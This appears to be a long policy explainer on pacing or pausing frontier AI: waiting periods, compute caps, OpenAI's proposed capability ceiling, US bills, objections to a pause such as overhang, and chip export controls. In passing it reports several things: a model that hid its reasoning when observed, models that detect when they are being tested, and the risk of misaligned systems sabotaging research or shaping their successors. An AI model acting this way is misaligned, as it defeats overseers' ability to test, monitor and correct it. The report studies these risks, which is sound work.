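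Inconclusive results are a harder problem. Testers could not tell whether Astra was safe, so they had not shown that its risk was unacceptable. A regulator that can block only models it has found too dangerous might have to allow the release of such a model. If the company had to show that its model was safe, the same result would keep the model off the market.

### Waiting periods

Anthropic and other companies have for years used AI to write code that filters training data and to speed up the mathematical operations on their chips. Amodei does not object to this. But he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to carry out what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds each successor without people taking part in the work or understanding the result. He proposes a waiting period as a way to draw a line between the two.

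A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to make future frontier models more capable. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

The rule becomes stricter as progress speeds up. A 90-day wait keeps a company's capability researchers one generation behind if the company completes a better model every 90 days, and three generations behind if it completes one every 30 days. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks even people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept a waiting period, since they would expect it to change little.

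The project's own version has a longer wait, letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The public would then probably use a model before the company's capability researchers did, and would have more time to respond to it. A longer wait also delays when a misaligned model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its aims.

A company could try to avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements, none of which counted as "significantly greater". It could also describe capability research as safety research. Auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this, but would drop the exemption for safety work if companies abused it.

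### Capability thresholds or compute caps

Amodei's last principle is to stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. A company whose model reached a threshold would have to provide evidence of specific safety properties before going further. An agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei doesn't suggest what they should be.

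A cap on research compute applies however capable the models are, without a trigger of this kind. In August the AI Futures Project proposed making companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable, including training. A company with a million chips could use only 50,000 of them for this work, but could still earn money from most of the rest.

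Regulators would struggle to separate safety research from capability research because many projects involve both. The AI Futures Project would avoid this problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results from the safety share of their compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share for capability research would pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. The AI Futures Project still assumes that research done with the safety share would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of the company's compute would, making the effective share for capability research about 10 percent. Companies might also keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it.

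Companies could also get around the customer share by having an outside firm generate training data with their models and send it back, or by training on records of what their customers did. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. Raising the customer share to 100 percent would turn the cap into a pause, though companies could stockpile data beforehand and their staff could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

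Before it came to prefer caps, the project thought in August that the ideal would be a limit on risk itself, if a government could run it well. Outside assessors would estimate the danger of each company's planned work, and the company would have to keep it below the limit. A fixed compute cap delays development mostly early on, while models are still relatively weak, but the project thinks extra time is most valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with safety research. A risk limit would also reward a company for choosing a safer design, or for withdrawing a model it had caught trying to influence its successor.

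But assessors would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and companies would press them for low figures. A government could also use a subjective assessment to punish a company it disliked, whereas a compute cap would treat all frontier companies alike.

The project's worked example shows how lenient such a limit might be. In it, a full-speed race carries a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover, and regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. That allows each of three frontier companies a risk of roughly 1 percent a month, so together they would reach 40 percent in about 17 months (1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 0.40). For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

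By December the project had decided against this approach for now, in the post *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, which Lifland cites. Amodei's thresholds are simpler than a limit on total risk, but they also depend on contested judgements about safety.

Caps seem the better choice while testing is as weak as it was for Astra, because auditors can measure how a company divides its chips more reliably than they can judge whether a model is safe. But caps would also slow harmless research, and they would not make a company withdraw a model that was already dangerous. They would need to cover all capability research, or companies would move chips between models, as OpenAI did in August.

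*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes thresholds for when automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. If companies crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that slowing down this way would do more good than harm, but they think the government should prepare for it now, because the strategy would be impossible to carry out without preparation.

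### The employees' statement and OpenAI's limit

The employees' statement of July 2026, which preceded Amodei's first essay, called for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 people from every US frontier company signed it. The official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted messages of support. Fist and Khan think the statement implies that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be very risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good response.

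The statement did not specify when anyone should use that option, so people with very different views could sign it. Zvi found people arguing afterward about when slowing down would be prudent, and even about whether to prepare. Opinion inside the companies varies widely. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that Jacob Coxon, a leading Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, told the BBC there was a strong chance that everyone could die in the immediate future at the current rate of progress. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is far more hopeful.

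OpenAI proposed its adjustable ceiling on superintelligence on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Amodei's thresholds would let companies advance once safety had caught up, but OpenAI's proposal could keep some limit in place even after researchers had solved alignment. Altman expects that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be.

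The two also want companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. A better model has lower perplexity.

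A developer can calculate perplexity with little compute during pretraining, so a rule based on it could take effect before a model was able to do much. But the score depends on the test text, and reinforcement learning can make a model much better at skills such as hacking without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI therefore wants to use other evaluations too.

At the first threshold, OpenAI would look mainly at monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Astra might struggle to pass this test because it wrote out less of its reasoning when it was being observed. Altman and Brockman don't give a figure for the limit or say who would enforce it.

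### What the companies have done voluntarily

Anthropic's current measures are much weaker than the law Amodei wants. The company's waiting period lasts only 14 days and exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Lifland's group expects the pretraining delay of at least six weeks to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the pretraining delay and that he will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress on security by January. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are due to follow. According to UA.News, the company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal.

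The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-September, after the company's two-week halt. OpenAI says a September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came at "a real competitive cost", and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

Outsiders have the same difficulty with the companies. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an engineer points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin in January. Anthropic decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. It kept releasing products in the meantime, including two new models on 9 November.

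The engineer does believe that Anthropic delayed something. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, the company disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The disclosure is reasonable evidence that the delay was real, but investors cannot learn from it what the company achieved during the delay.

Amodei answers that embedded evaluators will make such commitments verifiable. With employee-like access, they could read internal plans and check which models researchers were using, so a 14-day rule would be fairly easy to audit. But they could not make Anthropic keep the rule, which it describes as an experiment and can drop at any time. Amodei agrees that voluntary measures are insufficient, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public, and says only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

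### The bills in Congress and the president's opposition

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how directly they would slow development:

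- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Its main brake would be the power to block a model.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which would delay products more than development.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

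Only the SAFE AI Act would directly provide for pacing, and 18 months is longer than the 6 to 12 months within which Amodei fears a far more destructive swarm could appear.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. Amodei has moved towards that position. In June, Anthropic was willing to let Congress override state laws on frontier safety if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. By November, Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and said that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

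President Trump opposes slowing down. He told reporters in September that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins". He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. But his administration has supported some of the groundwork for pacing, including the accord on evaluators and a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

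The president's veto makes a strong law unlikely for now. After the November elections, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which 80,000 Hours thinks an AI bill could probably get. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

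Narrower measures have a better chance of becoming law. 80,000 Hours thinks some could win 70 to 90 Senate votes, and suggests requiring companies to secure their models against Chinese theft before they train more powerful ones. Congress could pass this requirement as a security measure, and it would still slow any company that failed to meet the standard.

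## The case that a pause would make AI less safe

Some people who take the danger of AI seriously would oppose a pause even if governments were ready to impose one, because they expect it to make a catastrophe more likely. Much of their case comes from the September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, set out the most detailed objections in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Another participant, Matthew Barnett, warned that a temporary pause could become indefinite. According to Astral Codex Ten, David Manheim, who favoured pausing until a regulator was in place, concluded afterwards that the two sides differed much more in their predictions than in their values. People who expected alignment to go well tended to oppose a pause.

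### Alignment research without stronger models

Belrose argues that people almost never get a complex system right on the first attempt. They watch how it misbehaves, correct it and try again. She thought alignment researchers could already align models at GPT-4's level pretty well, so if a pause had confined them to those models, they would have learned little about the ones that mattered.

Belrose's evidence is the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, which she calls the last "pause". Researchers then had no general-purpose system to experiment on, so they worked mostly on theory. She thinks this achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. She notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has admitted that its theoretical programme failed. She also doubts that governments could stop capability research without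 holding back alignment research, because the two overlap so much. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it better behaved and more useful.

Daniel Filan objected in the comments that the theorists got some things right, and that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* even described something like the direction of current alignment research. More importantly, a pause would not take existing models away. If development paused in late 2026, researchers would still have agents that can hack, cooperate with one another and recognise when they are being tested.

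In November 2026, METR's *Notes* reported on a project in which AI agents explored 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like bait. Researchers could work on this problem for years without a stronger model. But the problem has grown as models have become more capable, so a pause in 2023 would have left researchers with much less of it to study, as Amodei also argues.

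The argument is therefore somewhat weaker than it was in 2023. It still applies to abilities that only the next generation of models will have. One answer is to let safety researchers train stronger models under supervision during a pause. Belrose expects that officials would then have to judge whether each project might advance capabilities, and that this would slow safety work much as the US Food and Drug Administration slows medical research.

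Belrose's optimism about alignment itself is more doubtful. She calls neural networks "white boxes" because developers can read and change all their parameters. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the parameters in the direction that most improves the model's score. If a model were secretly planning to kill people, she argues, gradient descent would almost surely make the plan less likely, because it favours simple solutions and the plan would not improve the score. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes, among others, replied that training could instead produce a model that behaves well only towards people with power over it. Gradient descent does little to correct a hidden aim that never lowers the score, so the dispute is about how strongly training favours simplicity. Tests cannot easily settle it, because models such as Astra can often recognise when they are being tested.

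### Overhang

A limit on training does not stop engineers from making more chips or finding better methods. If these go unused, they build up potential, called overhang, that developers can use to advance suddenly when the limit ends. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden advances. Developers can use well-tested models to help control a new model that is only slightly stronger, but they lose that help if the new model is far ahead of everything they have tested.

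The size of an overhang is easiest to measure in effective compute, which is the physical compute in a training run multiplied by the improvement in software efficiency since some starting date. Suppose a government caps training runs at a fixed size for *t* years. If software becomes *a* times more efficient each year, the effective compute of the largest run still grows by a factor of aᵗ. If the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of *s* each year, and the largest run would normally grow with it, lifting the cap allows effective compute to jump by a further factor of sᵗ.

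With invented rates of *a* = 3 and *s* = 2, effective compute grows by a factor of 3³ = 27 over three years under the cap, and ending the cap multiplies it by another 2³ = 8. Without a cap, it would have grown by the same total factor of 216, but steadily, by a factor of six each year.

Published estimates of software progress vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a standard estimate of about 3× a year, based on data from 2012 to 2023. Its own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gives 16× to 60×. This analysis measures how quickly developers match an existing capability, which they can do partly by training on a stronger model's output. Under a worldwide cap, nobody would have a model above the limit to learn from. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends,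 guesses 10× a year, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 50×.

The chip figures are better supported. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the global stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. A November 2026 entry in its *Data Insights* puts the latest yearly growth in capacity at 2.6 times. The table uses a yearly growth rate of 3 times for the stock and applies each policy for three years.

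| Policy | Software gain per year | Growth in chip stock | Effective compute under the cap | Further jump when the cap ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, invented rates | 3× | 2× a year | 27× | 8× |
| Cap, central published rates | 10× | 3× a year | 1,000× | 27× |
| Cap, low software estimate | 2× | 3× a year | 8× | 27× |
| Cap, high software estimate | 50× | 3× a year | 125,000× | 27× |
| Cap, with chip production frozen at its current yearly level | 10× | Same amount added each year | 1,000× | 3× |
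| Cap, with no new chips | 10× | None | 1,000× | None |
| Cap, no new chips, and research limits assumed to slow software | 2× | None | 8× | None |

The frozen-production figure follows from the growth rate. When a stock triples in a year, two thirds of the stock at the end of that year is new. Three more years of the same output add 3 × ⅔ = 2 times that year-end stock, tripling it.

At the central rates, software gains under the cap are much larger than the jump at the end, so a fixed FLOP limit would soon stop working as a pause, whether or not it ended badly. A regulator could hold effective compute constant by cutting the limit tenfold every year, but lifting it after three years would then increase effective compute by a factor of 1,000 × 27 = 27,000 at once. Limits on chip production make the jump smaller, and limits on research reduce the gains made under the cap. Research limits are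 harder to enforce because officials can't count ideas the way they count chips.

The worry about an overhang is how fast training compute could grow once the cap ended. A 27-fold jump is roughly two years of normal growth, and a developer that already had the chips could make it in the months it takes to reorganise them and complete a run. AI would still be no more capable than it would have been without a pause. The compute in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), faster than the stock of chips. Three more years of that growth, with software improving tenfold a year, would multiply effective compute by 125,000, compared with 27,000 after the cap and the jump.

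### Whether software would keep improving

The table assumes that software improves at the same rate under a cap, which is probably too fast because many improvements help more as training runs grow. Ho cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of neural network in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A cap would stop developers from getting such gains by moving to larger runs.

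But the same property would make the jump larger. Physical compute rose 30-fold between those two sizes, while the older design would have needed about a 124-fold increase (30 × 26 ÷ 6.3) to achieve the same improvement. If researchers found methods like this during a pause, a 27-fold increase in chips could have the effect of a considerably larger increase with the older methods. These experiments used tiny training runs, and nobody knows how well the pattern holds at the frontier.

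*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models a closer link between chips and software, in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so slower compute growth slows algorithmic progress too. This suggests a limit on chip production would delay AI more than the table implies. But the model deliberately rules out AI that keeps accelerating its own software without more chips, which is now one of people's biggest worries. A cap on single training runs would also leave companies free to use their remaining chips for experiments.

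Restricting research alone looks less promising. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of scale as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress will fail unless governments limit compute too. Companies could keep getting more out of their existing methods by using more chips.

Belrose noted in 2023 that most pause proposals did not restrict chip development. She assumed that the performance per dollar of AI hardware would keep doubling every two and a half years, a 16-fold increase over ten years. Epoch AI now estimates that it is improving by 49 percent a year, which would compound to about 54-fold over ten years.

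### What happened with other technologies

In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases where an outside interruption was followed by unusually fast growth. He found only one, the land speed record. It barely moved between 1939 and 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Then drivers put jet engines in cars, and the record rose very fast for two years. Even so, it did not quite return to the earlier trend before it stalled again.

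Heninger suggests several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers move elsewhere while it lasts. Demand for the key input may also fall, which could happen with AI because it is one of the main markets for the chips it uses. He also cites nuclear power, whose advocates hope that lighter regulation would cut American construction costs by a factor of ten, back to the level of the 1960s. If the earlier downward trend in costs had continued unseen under regulation, they should instead fall by a factor of a million.

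A reader of the AI Impacts blog replied that progress in many technologies depends mostly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mostly on compute, which gets cheaper during a pause. This seems right for a cap that covers only large training runs, because companies would keep buying chips for inference and could switch them to training when the cap ended. The argument is less convincing for a broad halt that drives investors away.

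In a discussion of Heninger's post on LessWrong, another commenter proposed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships between the world wars, as an example. The United States expanded its fleet enormously after the treaty lapsed. Heninger found that the naval tonnage figures were too unreliable to use, and that navies grow mainly because of the international situation. World War II explains most of the American expansion, so the example provides little evidence about stored-up technology.

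In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a cap leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and they can then catch up with where they would have been without it. He doubts that they could catch up completely, because a run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better for a company that has recently completed one of 10²⁷, and a company that has been selling stronger models has more revenue, talent and data. He advises auditing training runs or raising the cap gradually instead of letting it simply expire.

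Belrose accepts that a gradual end to a pause is better but does not think it solves the problem, and a simple calculation supports her. If developers spent three years working off a 27-fold backlog while the chip stock kept tripling each year, the ceiling on training compute would have to rise ninefold a year, compared with the current fivefold growth. A longer phase-out would slow that growth, but legislators would have to keep to the schedule.

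### When only some developers stop

Belrose expects any realistic pause to leave out some important countries. Each government could gain great economic and military advantages by refusing to sign an agreement or by cheating on it. If only Western countries paused, she predicts, their least cautious researchers would work for foreign companies, often without leaving home, and illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad. Other governments would use the pause to try to get ahead. Less careful developers would then have the most advanced AI.

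Companies within a country face a similar problem if a pause is voluntary, because those that care most about safety are the most likely to pause. A law can bind all of them, but they would still look for loopholes. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a developer can do with limited compute. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips.

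Some people who would welcome a worldwide pause have the same doubts about a partial one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that he would immediately pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, but that he was less sure a partial pause would be good. He saw a risk of more than 10 percent that AI would transform the world within a few years, before adequate protections existed.

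The prospects for a complete pause have not obviously improved. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute considers the necessary cooperation between companies and governments "highly unrealistic" at present, as the Associated Press reported in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* (2026). Amodei ranks a full slowdown or pause as the hardest international agreement to reach, after a ban on uses such as making biological weapons, shared testing, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He thinks that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. His argument supports slower development, but a country that stopped altogether would give up more.

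How much of its lead a country loses by pausing depends on how fast its rivals advance without it. Suppose a leading country is seven months ahead and stops. If its rivals continue at full speed, they catch up in seven months. If they advance only half as fast because they have nobody to copy, they take 14. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that Chinese developers rely a good deal on copying, so a short American pause might do less harm than Belrose feared.

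A critic in the comments accused Belrose of attacking a straw man, since many advocates saw a pause as a stopgap that would allow stronger international regulation. Belrose rightly answered that advocates could not assume this, and had to consider whether a pause that failed to spread would be worse than none. Let *p* be the chance that one country's pause leads to a global one, *B* the reduction in risk if it does, and *H* the added risk if it does not. The pause is worth trying if p × B > (1 − p) × H. For example, if a global pause would lower the risk by 8 percentage points and a failed attempt would raise it by 2 (both figures are invented), *p* has to exceed 20 percent.

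The 2023 participants also disagreed about what history implies for *p*. Gerald Monroe argued that the spread of nuclear weapons showed that a pause was impossible. Manheim replied that more countries would have nuclear weapons without international cooperation, and mentioned the successful bans on human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals. He thought most treaties do some good without fully achieving their aims. But he told Monroe that the nuclear comparison had convinced him a full moratorium would be harder than he had thought.

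### When a temporary pause does not end

Barnett worries that the people who start a pause will not control how long it lasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of his essay, governments have made several temporary moratoria permanent, including those on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering. Regulators can also become so strict that an industry practically stops, as happened with the construction of American nuclear plants. He thinks an indefinite pause would either collapse and release a large overhang, or require increasingly harsh international pressure to sustain, which could lead to a global enforcement state.

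Heninger's work on overhang supports the first part of this argument. The coalition that wins a ban usually still exists when the ban is due to expire, and by then it has the advantage of defending the status quo. The industry that opposes it has less money and influence than before. Scientists stopped experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and let them resume after a conference the next year, but under strict guidelines. The rules are still tighter than they were before the moratorium.

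PauseAI wants an AI pause that lasts until developers can guarantee safety, which could be especially hard to end. A fixed expiry date avoids this, but the pause would end whether or not anyone had solved the problem that justified it.

Scott Alexander doubts that a pause could last, because he expects people to stop supporting a ban once it interferes with their laptops and gaming computers. When he adjusted an online forecasting model to severely limit developers' computing power, he could delay the predicted arrival of transformative AI from 2040 to 2070 at the latest. Manheim came to accept that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but not that a rule would last indefinitely after everyone agreed it was irrelevant.

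Never resuming AI development could be very harmful. In 2023 Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent. But he thought that without AI there was a greater than 50 percent chance that within a century humanity would either destroy itself, most likely with engineered pathogens, or fall into severe economic and political decline. He still supported short, carefully designed pauses because he expected these other dangers to take generations to develop. His figures are personal guesses, and they are a much stronger argument against abandoning AI than against delaying it by a few years.

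In a recent paper on the interests of people alive today, Bostrom goes further and mostly favours moving fast. Häggström discusses the paper in *Full speed ahead* (2026) and calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Which pauses these objections apply to

| Objection | Applies most to | Applies least to |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers lack stronger models to study | Every pause, including a global one that everyone obeys | A pause that starts late, when existing models already show the dangerous behaviour |
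| Overhang | A temporary pause that ends abruptly while chips and methods accumulate | A permanent halt, a gradual end, or a pause that also limits chips and research |
| Careful developers lose their lead | A unilateral, voluntary or leaky pause | A global pause with effective enforcement |
| The pause becomes indefinite | A pause that lasts until someone proves AI safe | A short pause with a fixed end |

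A short pause produces little overhang. If the stock of chips triples every year, it grows only about 1.7 times in six months. But a short pause may also achieve little. Participants in the 2023 debate pointed out that companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training runs, so the pause proposed in the open letter might not have delayed them at all.

Opponents of a pause cannot count both the overhang and the lost lead in full for the same company because, as Stein-Perlman notes, both depend on whether the company can catch up afterward. If it can quickly return to where it would have been, the overhang is large but the company regains most of its position, whereas if it can only resume at its old speed, it stays behind but does not jump ahead suddenly. A pause that never ends also cannot release an overhang unless it collapses or developers evade it.

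Belrose gives two independent reasons for opposing a pause. She thinks advocates will probably never get the global pause they want, and that even if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny too likely. Someone who rejected her fear of tyranny could accept most of her other points and still support a global pause, provided it covered chip production and had a plausible plan for ending.

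### Opponents who doubt the danger

The LessWrong post *Why I'm not doing PauseAI* argues that AI is still very far from dangerous levels of capability, too far to justify stopping now, and that people could have used the same case for a pause to stop progress in computing in the 1990s. It treats a pause as a last resort because of the benefits people would lose. Like Belrose, it predicts that safety researchers would end up doing pure philosophy during a pause because they would have no relevant system to study.

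Some critics of a pause object mainly to who would run it. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records an exchange with antra, an online commentator who opposes a pause because it would give governments and committees more power. Antra's correspondent thinks a committee with a serious task and a clear goal can do good work.

*Why I'm not doing PauseAI* accepts that developers should probably stop if AI approaches dangerous capabilities before safety knowledge is good enough. Anyone who agrees, and who considers the Hugging Face break-in an early sign of such capabilities, already has a reason to support a pause.

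## The case for denying advanced chips to rival states

Belrose's warning that a Western pause would put less careful developers in front assumes that those developers could keep advancing. Governments that control the supply of advanced chips can try to stop them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei doubts that anyone could persuade authoritarian states to stop building AI, but he thinks democracies could slow them down for a few years by refusing to sell them chips and chipmaking equipment. Democracies could use some of that time to build AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead. In an interview with Schneider of ChinaTalk, he gave the example of a country that is two years ahead and spends six months on safety.

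### What a longer lead could buy

The US government has given a different reason for its controls. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department office that runs them, tightened the rules, it said it wanted to keep China from using the technology to modernise its military. A government with only that aim could still develop AI as fast as possible, whereas on the safety argument a longer lead is useful only if the leader gives up some of it by slowing down. Companies and legislators also argue about who should profit from chip sales and whether American buyers should come first.

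The time that chip controls add for safety work equals the months they add to the lead multiplied by the fraction of any lead that the leading developers use for extra caution. By ChinaTalk's estimates, Chinese developers would fall about seven months further behind if they could not follow American work so closely. If chip controls added a similar seven months, and companies gave up a third of their lead, as Kokotajlo's audience expected, safety researchers would gain a little over two months. If companies gave up none of their lead, researchers would gain no time. A misaligned American system would be just as dangerous if its nearest Chinese rival were a year behind.

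Controls could also reduce the number of developers that need to coordinate. Amodei argues that if only companies in democracies can train frontier models, a common legal framework can manage the race between them without first needing a treaty with China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that states that regulate frontier training at home would have little reason to supply chips to a country that does not, since an unsafe system built there could harm them too.

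Under that proposal, chips would also give suppliers bargaining power. A company has to keep buying new generations of chips to stay at the frontier, so suppliers can threaten to cut it off or offer access in return for safety assurances they can verify. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries, and admit any country willing to meet its standards. Either offer works only if the United States is willing to relax its controls for a country that complies.

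So far Washington has traded access to chip technology for things unrelated to AI safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the bureau lifted licence requirements on chip-design software in July 2025 after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies. The next month it let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell modified chips in China in return for giving the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. The first deal suggests that China will make concessions for access to chip technology.

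Export controls do not require anyone to use the lead to improve safety. Amodei's plan also needs domestic regulation, which Congress has not passed and President Trump opposes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that countries that abandon safety oversight to get ahead accept permanent risks for temporary benefits. A government could avoid this by combining export controls with strict rules for its own companies. If it uses the lead only to develop AI faster, most of the safety case for the controls disappears, leaving only the option of slowing down later, which a country in a close race might not have. Anthropic warns that loosening the controls could produce such a race by 2028.

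One can support the controls without sharing Amodei's view of the rivalry. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with him about export controls but rejects his aggressively adversarial framing.

### How the controls work

Anyone shipping a listed chip to a restricted destination needs a licence from the bureau. Officials refuse almost every application under a "presumption of denial", but weigh each one under case-by-case review. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

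Officials decide which chips to list mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. For a chip that performs T trillion operations a second on numbers b bits long,

TPP = T × b

Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The rules also consider performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Otherwise a buyer could get around the limit by combining many small chips that each fell below it.

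*Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the October 2022 controls blocked advanced chips, the software and machines for making them, and the components for building those machines. But the first chip threshold was easy to design around. It covered powerful chips only if they could also exchange data with one another very fast, so Nvidia slowed that connection and kept selling otherwise similar chips to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on such chips. The bureau has changed the rules repeatedly since.

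| Date | Change | Consequence for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | They lose direct access to Nvidia's best chips |
| October 2023 | New tests of total performance and performance density | They lose the modified chips too |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment; 140 more Chinese entities on the trade blacklist | Making AI chips at home becomes harder |
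| January–May 2025 | President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would limit chip sales to most of the world; the Trump administration abandons it | Access through other countries stays open |
| April–August 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence for its weaker H20 chip, then gets one | H20 sales stop and later become legal again |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips | They can legally buy much stronger chips |
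| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Renting chips abroad becomes harder |

The trade blacklist leaves gaps because it applies only to listed companies. Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's efforts to make high-bandwidth memory, was not on it in September 2025 and could still buy American equipment.

### The H200 decision

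The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. That includes Nvidia's H200 but excludes its next generation, Blackwell, whose B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders and that the buyer screens remote users. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, so China can get at most a third of the two countries' combined supply.

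*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the decision as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Officials approved many more chips than Chinese companies seem to have bought. A House committee revealed that the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). But H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports, and Nvidia has since said it has stopped selling H200s there. China's computing power therefore probably grew much less than the approvals would have allowed, though not because of American policy.

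### The rule on overseas data centres

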